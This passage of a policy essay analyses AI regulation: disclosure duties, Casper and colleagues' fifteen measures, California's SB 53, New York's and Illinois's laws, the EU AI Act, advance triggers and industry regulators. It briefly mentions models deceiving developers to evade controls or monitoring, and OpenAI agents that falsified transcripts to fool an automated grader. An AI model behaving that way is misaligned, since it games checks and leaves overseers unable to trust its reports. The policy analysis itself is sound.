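The law can make companies collect less evidence as well as publish less. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice warning companies about engineers who report a possible design fault by email, because an opposing lawyer may later show the message to a jury. A company may therefore find it safest not to write down a possible fault unless a rule requires it.

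Casper and colleagues also argue that the published evidence is lopsided. Researchers can easily count a model's openly insulting remarks, but its subtler associations about different groups are harder to measure. Technology companies have employed or funded most computer science professors at some point. According to Casper and colleagues, five of the seventeen academics behind the 2024 proposal had company ties that the article did not list. A note added to the article in October 2024 acknowledged that several had unlisted affiliations. Ease of measurement and company ties affect which questions researchers ask, though they don't make a finding wrong.

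When companies have no duty to report, a lack of evidence of danger is only weak evidence that a technology is safe, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose officials see a 20 per cent chance that a technology is dangerous. If it is, and companies don't have to report, evidence of the danger has a 10 per cent chance of coming out within a year. After a year without such evidence, officials should lower their estimate only to about 18 per cent. If companies have to report, and evidence of a real danger has an 80 per cent chance of coming out, a year without it should lower the estimate to about 5 per cent.

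With the earlier figures, the threshold for acting starts at 40. A quiet year raises it to about 44 without a reporting duty and to 200 with one. Supporters of waiting would therefore gain a good deal from such a duty, because if AI is as safe as they think, the reports would help them show it.

### Fifteen ways to produce evidence

Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which cover what developers may do with AI, from process rules, which cover how they go about it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a requirement for nutrition labels is a process rule. They accept that a lack of evidence can be a good reason to postpone a substantive rule, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules, because those rules produce the missing evidence.

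"Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy" (2025) proposes fifteen measures to help governments identify and study AI risks, and compares how far seven governments had enacted them by February 2025. Most of the measures concern documents that developers of frontier systems would have to write.

| Measure | Enacted | Partly enacted |
|---|---|---|
| A public institute to study AI risks | Canada, EU, South Korea, UK, US | None |
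| Registration of frontier models | China, EU, South Korea | None |
| A record of each model's intended uses and basic facts | EU | China, South Korea |
| Risk assessments by the developer | EU, South Korea | China |
| Risk assessments by independent outsiders | None | China, EU, South Korea |
| Plans to reduce risks to society | EU | China, South Korea |
| Reports on use and effects after release | EU | None |
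| A record of security measures | EU | China |
| A record of computing power used | None | EU |
| A record of shutdown procedures | None | EU |
| Access to the documents, redacted for the public and complete for officials | None | China, EU, South Korea |
| Power for courts to compare developers' documents | None | None |
| Labels on AI-generated content | China | EU, South Korea |
| Protection for whistleblowers | China, EU | None |
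| Reports of serious incidents | EU | None |

Britain, Canada and the United States, three of the countries with institutes to study the danger, had enacted none of the other fourteen measures. Brazil, the seventh government, had only a bill. The EU was less far ahead than the table suggests, because most of the AI Act's duties did not yet apply. Several governments have since passed disclosure laws, which the next section covers.

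The measure that nobody had adopted would let a court compare a defendant's records with those of its competitors. If one developer tested its model for a danger and another skipped the test, a victim's lawyer could point to the difference. Casper and colleagues expect this to make developers compete to write better safety plans.

### Is a duty to disclose just another regulation?

A disclosure duty is a regulation, so someone who wants proof of market failure before any regulation can demand it here too. But hidden information is itself a market failure, and officials can identify it before anyone gets hurt. The duty therefore satisfies a waiting rule that requires only an identified market failure, but not one that requires evidence of harm. A consistent supporter of the second rule has to explain where that evidence is supposed to come from.

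Casper and colleagues answer the complaint about cost by noting that process rules are usually lighter than substantive ones, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had already promised some of the most burdensome measures on the list. They call the risk of unnecessary paperwork practically negligible. That conclusion is hasty, because much of the GDPR consists of process rules by their definition, and it appears to have deterred many small app developers. A threshold that limits the rules to leading models would help, since those models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop and one-person firms would be exempt. But Bengio and colleagues warn that thresholds based on training compute may miss models that gain ability by using more computing power when they answer.

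In the earlier model, with the original figures, waiting had an expected cost of 12. Suppose a disclosure duty costs 0.5 and, by bringing warnings sooner, lowers s from 0.05 to 0.03. Waiting then costs 8.5 including the duty, less than the 10 it costs to act at once with an early rule that is sure to work. The duty breaks even if it lowers s by a quarter of a percentage point. These numbers are invented, but they show why a cheap rule that improves the warning can be worth more than an expensive one aimed at the danger.

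Opponents also fear that disclosure will lead to stricter rules. Casper and colleagues reply that this would happen only if the information persuaded people, which is the purpose of basing policy on evidence. This is a good answer to anyone who says they are waiting for proof, but it does not address the possibility that the institution collecting the reports will seek more powers whatever they contain. The institution may also last far longer than lawmakers intended, as radio licensing did.

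AI companies disagree more about giving a government power to stop a release than about disclosure. Anthropic and OpenAI want the law to protect whistleblowers throughout the industry. OpenAI also supports compulsory incident reports and independent audits, and Google accepts annual audits, though at first these would check only whether a company had followed its own procedures. Even Meta, which says little about public reporting, proposes to give the government partly trained models and help from its technical staff. According to *The US is pressing Meta to let it review its AI* (Stanciuc, 2026), Meta was still the only major American developer in June 2026 that had not agreed to federal review of its models.

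Who receives the information also matters. The regulator Zuckerberg objected to would follow the model of FINRA, which oversees American stockbrokers under the SEC's supervision. Its main rival in Washington is a voluntary body like the one that rates films. Constantin (2026) points out in *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run* that the industry would run either one. Such a body could have excellent information and still share little of it with the public or Congress.

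The California Report favors a "trust but verify" approach, in which developers report what they know and independent experts check it. Tobacco companies distorted public understanding even when good evidence was available, which shows why the checking matters. But even checked reports are of little use to officials who have not decided what they would do if one revealed a problem.

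## Rules prepared in advance and triggered by warnings

A government can prepare for frontier AI by deciding how it would respond to a warning before the warning comes. It can set a trigger in advance, meaning a finding that brings a stated duty or power into effect. A town on a river can do much the same by deciding in summer that its flood barrier will close whenever the upstream gauge reads five metres, so that nobody has to debate the danger during a flood.

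### What preparation is worth

In the earlier example, a dangerous technology has a 1 per cent chance of causing disaster each year, the response delay is five years, and waiting has an expected cost of 12. If officials have already drafted the rule and a trigger brings it into force within a year of the warning, s falls from 0.05 to 0.01 and the expected cost falls to 4.

The real gain would be smaller, because a rule written before anybody has seen the danger may miss it. Suppose the rule has an even chance of working, and the government needs the full five years if it fails. Then s is 0.03 and the cost is 8. A trigger can also go off when the technology is safe. If that happens a quarter of the time, false alarms add 2, for a total of 10. That is still 2 less than the cost of waiting, so the government should spend at most 2 on preparing. Imposing the same unreliable rule immediately would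 cost 15.

Six arrangements lie between waiting and full regulation, and most real laws combine several.

| Arrangement | What it takes in | What it sets off | How it fails | What it changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting and disclosure | Incidents, test results, safety plans | Official attention, and fines for silence | Narrow definitions; nobody acts on the reports | Lowers s |
| Independent audit | A company's internal records | A finding, usually public | The company picks and pays the auditor | Lowers s; raises e if firms follow the rules better |
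| Trigger tied to tests | A model's score | Stated safeguards, or a halt | The test is poor, or the threshold is out of date | Lowers s, and K while models stay below the threshold |
| Standby emergency power | A grave incident or finding | An order to restrict or withdraw a model | Officials abuse it, or hesitate | Lowers s and L |
| Staged release | Experience with a small group of users | Wider release, or none | It misses harm inside the company, and nobody can recall published weights | Lowers L and s |
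| Expiry date | The calendar, ideally with a review | A vote, or the end of the rule | A good rule lapses too | Lowers K |

### Three states, one template

California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. The law applies to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and it places heavier duties on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The full text is in AGORA's archive of AI laws as *California SB 53* (2025).

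These large developers must publish and follow a safety framework that describes how they test for catastrophic risk and what they do about the results. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that a model commits without real human oversight, or a model evading control. Every three months, by default, developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from using their models internally. This is useful because the model that led the attack on Hugging Face was one OpenAI never meant to release.

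Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Three of the four kinds of incident require actual harm:

1. Someone gains access to a model's weights, and death or injury results.
2. A catastrophic risk comes about and does harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results.
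4. A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such deception do not count.

The reporting duty ought to supply early evidence, but it mostly follows the harm version of the waiting rule. An airline regulator would learn little if pilots had to report only crashes. None of the 2026 break-ins is known to have killed or injured anyone. Anthropic found no concealment in its four incidents, so they probably fall outside the definition. OpenAI's agents did falsify transcripts, but they did it to fool an automated grader, and lawyers could argue at length about whether that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

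An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee records that amendments narrowed the definition by limiting some kinds of incident to those that cause harm. They also lowered the maximum fine, which had been $10 million. The final maximum is $1 million per violation, or 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for the smallest company that can be fined. Developers with annual revenue below $500 million must also report incidents, but the law sets no fine for those that don't.

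New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Polk's *New York Joins California* (2026). The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies California's thresholds and its four kinds of incident, but it allows 72 hours for a report instead of 15 days and raises the fine for repeat violations to $3 million. California's 15 days run from the discovery of an incident, while New York's 72 hours can begin once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred. OpenAI took about eight weeks to understand what was already in its records, and New York's wording gives a company less to gain from failing to put the facts together.

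Illinois followed in July with its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which has the same thresholds and 72-hour limit. Its main addition is a compulsory audit. The table compares the three laws with the EU's duties on general-purpose models, discussed below.

| Law | Takes effect | Time to report an incident | Outside checks | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | 15 days | None required | $1 million |
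| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | 72 hours | None required | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois | January 2027; framework and audit from January 2028 | 72 hours | Yearly audit | $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU, general-purpose models | August 2025; fines from August 2026 | 2 to 15 days under the code of practice, depending on the harm | Outside evaluation in most cases, under the code | €15 million or 3 per cent of world turnover, whichever is higher |

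Lawmakers estimate that the three states make up about 40 per cent of the American AI market (Dougherty 2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) concludes that together they have set a national standard in practice, because no leading developer will keep its models out of all three.

It is too early to say whether developers are complying. California keeps incident reports out of its public records, and its first anonymised summary is not due until January 2027. New York's is due in 2028 and Illinois's in 2029. California's lawsuit against OpenAI shows that a state can have many suspicions and still learn little, and the suit's main claims rest on law much older than SB 53.

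None of the three laws specifies what officials should do after they receive a report. Officials can read, share and count the reports, and the attorney general can sue a company that fails to file one. But these laws don't let officials order a company to stop using a dangerous model that it has properly reported.

### Who audits the plan

From 2028, a large AI developer in Illinois must hire an independent auditor every year. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor may see unredacted documents, although the company can forbid copying or require the work to be done on its premises. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. Skipping the audit is a violation. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that neither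 California nor New York has a comparable requirement.

The audit covers compliance with the law, which mostly means whether the company has published a framework and followed it. A company that follows a weak framework should therefore pass. The auditor must also assess internal controls, including whether the people responsible have real authority, and this could be the more useful part. An auditor might have exposed the weakness behind OpenAI's response to the June alert by asking beforehand who could stop an evaluation and on what grounds.

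The company still decides whom to hire next year. Rating agencies also had no formal stake in the outcome, but they depended on the banks for their fees and gave AAA grades to the mortgage securities that AIG insured.

An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have required audits from 2030, to give the young AI auditing industry time to grow, according to another analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The final law left out the requirement. SB 813, which the governor signed on 9 September 2026, tries to build up the industry first. It gives a state agency until January 2028 to write criteria for "independent verification organizations" and procedures for removing those that are careless or have conflicts of interest, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). A companion law creates a state register of AI auditors, according to CIO Dive.

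No company has to hire one of these organisations, but a developer that fears lawsuits has some reason to pay for an audit. In court, an audit done to the agreed standard will be "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a claim that an AI system caused harm. This incentive is weak for the largest harms, since a company cannot lose more than it owns.

### Europe's standby powers

The EU's AI Act comes closer to a full trigger. Its duties on general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold, carries "systemic risk", and the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks. The developer must then test the model, reduce the risks, protect the weights and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice explains how to do this. Meta refused to sign it, but the duties apply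 whether or not a developer signs.

In *Radical Optionality*, the legal scholars Winter and Bullock (2026) compare the code with the American state laws. European developers must write a detailed framework and a separate report on each model, and must send some of these documents to the Commission's AI Office. The state laws mainly require companies to publish what the leading ones already published. Publication lets outsiders find faults, but companies can include details in confidential documents that they would not make public.

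The Act also lets a panel of independent scientists send the AI Office a formal alert when it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU. The Commission can then demand documents and test the model itself. If it finds a serious risk, it can require safeguards, restrict the model or have it withdrawn from the market. None of these steps needs a new law, so the EU could skip the lawmaking stage, which took five years for online platforms.

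These rules have three weaknesses. Officials still have to judge how serious the risk is, and there is no test score at which they must act. The Commission gained its power to fine only in August 2026, and Winter and Bullock report that the AI Office has struggled to hire the experts it needs. Withdrawing a model from the European market also doesn't stop a company from running it inside its own laboratory in California.

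### Thresholds that companies set for themselves

SB 53 also contains a trigger, but each company writes its own, in a framework that must define the thresholds for judging a model dangerous. The state can fine a large developer for breaking its framework, but the developer may rewrite it at any time if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A company whose new model crossed a threshold could therefore raise the threshold and explain why.

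Anthropic has both used such triggers and weakened them. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, tied stricter safeguards to a model's test results. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would help somebody make a biological or chemical weapon. In February 2026, according to Time magazine, it rewrote the policy and dropped its promise to stop training more capable models if it could not guarantee adequate safeguards. The company reasoned that stopping alone would achieve little while its competitors carried on. OpenAI's framework similarly lets the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

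These clauses are understandable because a company loses customers when a trigger binds it alone, and the public gains little if another company releases the same ability a month later. A trigger in law would bind every company, at least within one country.

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2" that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Anthropic had also paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. As an experiment in staged internal release, it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on AI capabilities. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay, so the company's leaders made the decision on their own judgement rather than in response to a trigger.

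The AI Futures Project estimated in December that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Smaller-scale research continues at Anthropic, and its rivals have not stopped. If a disaster has a 1 per cent chance of happening in a year, a three-day postponement changes the probability of disaster by less than 0.0001. The delay is more useful if Anthropic uses the six weeks to fix something, as it says it will, but outsiders will be able to judge that only from the next model.

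Fixed thresholds also go out of date. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Winter and Bullock observe that a few months later the Chinese company DeepSeek built a leading model on a base whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. That figure leaves out earlier experiments, but the bill would still not have covered the model, and changing the threshold would have taken another Act. Winter and Bullock would rather let an agency define a frontier model and update the definition. SB 53 adopts only part of this approach. From January 2027, a state department must recommend changes to the law's definitions every year, but they take effect only if the legislature adopts them.

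### June 2026: acting without prepared rules

The United States had no such arrangement at the federal level when it first wanted one. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an order on AI and cybersecurity that told officials to build a classified benchmark of models' hacking abilities and design a "voluntary framework" under which developers could let the government examine a powerful model before release. The government would have up to 30 days with a model before the developer offered it to other trusted partners. A May draft had said 90 days, and some in the industry had wanted 14, according to BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026) gives 1 August as the deadline for the framework. The order ruled out "mandatory governmental licensing,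 preclearance, or permitting".

Ten days later, with the framework still unwritten, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. The Brennan Center (2026) describes the measure as a "chaotic federal ban on foreigners" using Claude Fable 5, the publicly available version of Claude Mythos 5. Export controls were designed to keep sensitive goods and knowledge from other countries, not to decide when a chatbot is safe to sell.

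For two weeks it was unclear whether Anthropic was a special case. Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, thought OpenAI's case answered the question. On 26 June OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would at first offer GPT-5.6 only to organisations the government had vetted. It added that such a process should not become "the long-term default" (RANE, *From Laissez Faire to Licensing*, 2026). Anthropic's models returned on 1 July, after 19 days.

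The government acted ten days after an order that had promised a voluntary process, whereas the fastest case in the earlier table took five years from first warning to working rule. The break-in involving Mythos 5 that Anthropic disclosed later that summer showed that the concern was not far-fetched. But a ban on foreign customers would not have prevented it, because Anthropic itself was using the model at the time.

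The government had not published a threshold for the models to cross, so other developers could not tell how to avoid the same treatment, and nobody could judge whether the 19 days had prevented anything. Axios' *AI+ Government* calls the result a "shadow AI policy" of case-by-case interventions. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* includes the harsher view that this was the worst form of licensing, "an arbitrary, post-hoc system". It also raises the suspicion that the administration was punishing Anthropic, which had quarrelled with it for almost a year over military uses of Claude. That suspicion may be unfair, but an official who acts without stated criteria has no good way to refute it, so rules prepared in advance protect the regulator's reputation as well as the company's business.

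The episode also showed how little "voluntary" meant. Just Security, a law and policy journal, argued that the administration could not lawfully create a licensing scheme without authority from Congress, and that courts would quickly block an attempt. But both companies had reason to cooperate anyway, because a dispute with the government is expensive. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, warns that an administration able to block a laboratory's revenue can extract concessions, which may be reasonable at first and political later. Anthropic itself thinks the government should be able to block unsafe releases, which is a good reason to write that power into law.

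The benchmark in the June order may prove useful. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* notes that a proper mandatory scheme would need a benchmark that can show when a model has crossed a dangerous line. But this one covers only hacking. It is also classified, so developers cannot use it as a target, although the government can still act on it. According to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), the administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August and did not publish it. The Information reported in November that officials were still refusing to release details.

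The framework also applies only once a model is released, so it probably would not have covered the internal model behind the attack on Hugging Face five weeks after the order.

### Capacity first

Winter and Bullock propose "radical optionality", in which governments avoid heavy regulation for now but spend freely on the ability to regulate later. Governments would collect reports from developers, protect whistleblowers, pay for independent testing, help companies guard model weights and hire far more experts than they need today. Winter and Bullock argue that there is a real chance of an AI transition as large as the Industrial Revolution within ten years, and that regulatory institutions take years to build. They think the effect on innovation would be negligible. For example, a reporting rule that the Biden administration proposed would have required about five companies to send an email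 every few months.

In the earlier terms, preparing rules in advance is an attempt to lower s and raise e while keeping K close to zero. It answers the supporters of waiting with their own reasoning, because it treats regulation as an option and commits resources to keeping that option usable. Congress did the opposite in 2000, when it took away the power to regulate swaps.

The "radical" part is weaker. Winter and Bullock argue that even if a measure has a 95 per cent chance of being wasted, the remaining 5 per cent would justify the cost "a thousand times over". This argument has the same problem with L as before, and it doesn't help a government choose between two projects when it cannot fund both.

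A larger gap is that they do not say what finding should prompt a move from preparation to regulation. They say government should act when it becomes clear that regulation is needed, which is close to the wording that has kept governments waiting in other industries. They mention rules that take effect when a stated condition is met, but only as one way to keep regulation flexible. Good information shortens the time it takes to recognize a problem, and experienced staff shorten implementation, but without a trigger or a standby power, a legislature still has to pass a law between those two stages.

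The two scholars leave emergency powers out because an official who can shut a model down in a crisis can also use that power against a company he dislikes. Their example, published in April, was the government's dispute with Anthropic, and a better one came in June. They also accept that an agency with new powers may look for ways to use them, and they answer that elected politicians should supervise it. That offers little protection when the politicians themselves are looking for ways to use the powers. But the government already had export controls, so it had a carelessly designed emergency power even without a careful new one. After the July attack, LawAI, the institute where both scholars work, asked for compulsory incident reports, power to investigate, and "well-defined government response capabilities" before the next major incident.

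### Registers and private regulators

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, has proposed two schemes. In 2023 she and two co-authors called for a national register of large AI models. Developers would give the government confidential details of each model, much as companies must register before they trade. New York and Illinois have taken a step towards this. Large developers may not build or run a frontier model in either state unless they file a current disclosure statement and pay a share of the regulator's costs. The statement lists owners and contacts but contains almost no information about the models.

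A register's main benefit is that officials know what exists and whom to call. The power to refuse or cancel a registration makes a register stronger, but critics fear that power because it amounts to licensing. Much depends on how the law is drafted. Under the Radio Act of 1912, Hoover knew who was broadcasting but could not stop the interference. A register with no power attached lowers s only if someone else can act on the information in it.

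Her second scheme, proposed with Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, is a regulatory market. The government would set a required outcome, such as a ceiling on some risk, and license private regulators to achieve it. Each developer would have to hire one of them. Private regulators could pay staff more than a ministry does and change their methods faster, and they would compete to find cheaper ways of meeting the target.

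Private regulators might also compete to be lenient. The government is supposed to prevent this by revoking the licences of those that miss the target, but that is hard when the harm is rare. Suppose the ceiling is a 0.1 per cent chance of catastrophe a year, and a lax regulator lets its clients run at 1 per cent. It would still have about a 90 per cent chance of going ten years without a catastrophe. The government would therefore have to inspect the regulator's methods, which requires much of the expertise the market was meant to replace. Winter and Bullock similarly argue that a competent public office is a basic part of the plan. The market would work better for fraud or biased hiring, because those harms are common enough to count. SB 813 is a cautious version that provides for designated private experts but doesn't require anyone to use them.

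### An industry body

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, favours an industry body modelled on FINRA, the stockbrokers' regulator. Brokers who deal with the public generally have to join FINRA and pay for it. FINRA writes rules, inspects firms, and fines or expels those that misbehave, while the SEC approves its rules and can overrule it. An equivalent for AI could hire from the industry at industry salaries, and could update a test in weeks, while an agency might take a year. It would probably raise e, since people who understand the models would write the rules. A trigger in its rulebook would also bind every member, which would remove Anthropic's reason for abandoning its promise.

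The comparison is weak because frontier AI has far fewer firms. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, so a handful of them cannot easily run it for their own benefit. The United States has perhaps five or six leading frontier AI developers, and they would be writing rules for themselves and for any newcomer that hoped to compete. They could make those rules too soft, or costly enough to keep others out. FINRA's record is also mixed. A review that its own board commissioned in 2009 found that its examiners had missed chances to uncover the Stanford investment fraud.

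Brokers' failures are frequent and mostly small, so FINRA learns from them every year. An AI body would get far less practice and would depend heavily on its members to report embarrassing near misses. It would also need a public supervisor with the knowledge and legal power to overrule it. Meta objects that the people running such a regulator might be too strict, but the harder question is who would supervise it as the SEC supervises FINRA. The government's existing testing centre has no power to stop a release, and Winter and Bullock put its funding at about a tenth of its British counterpart's.
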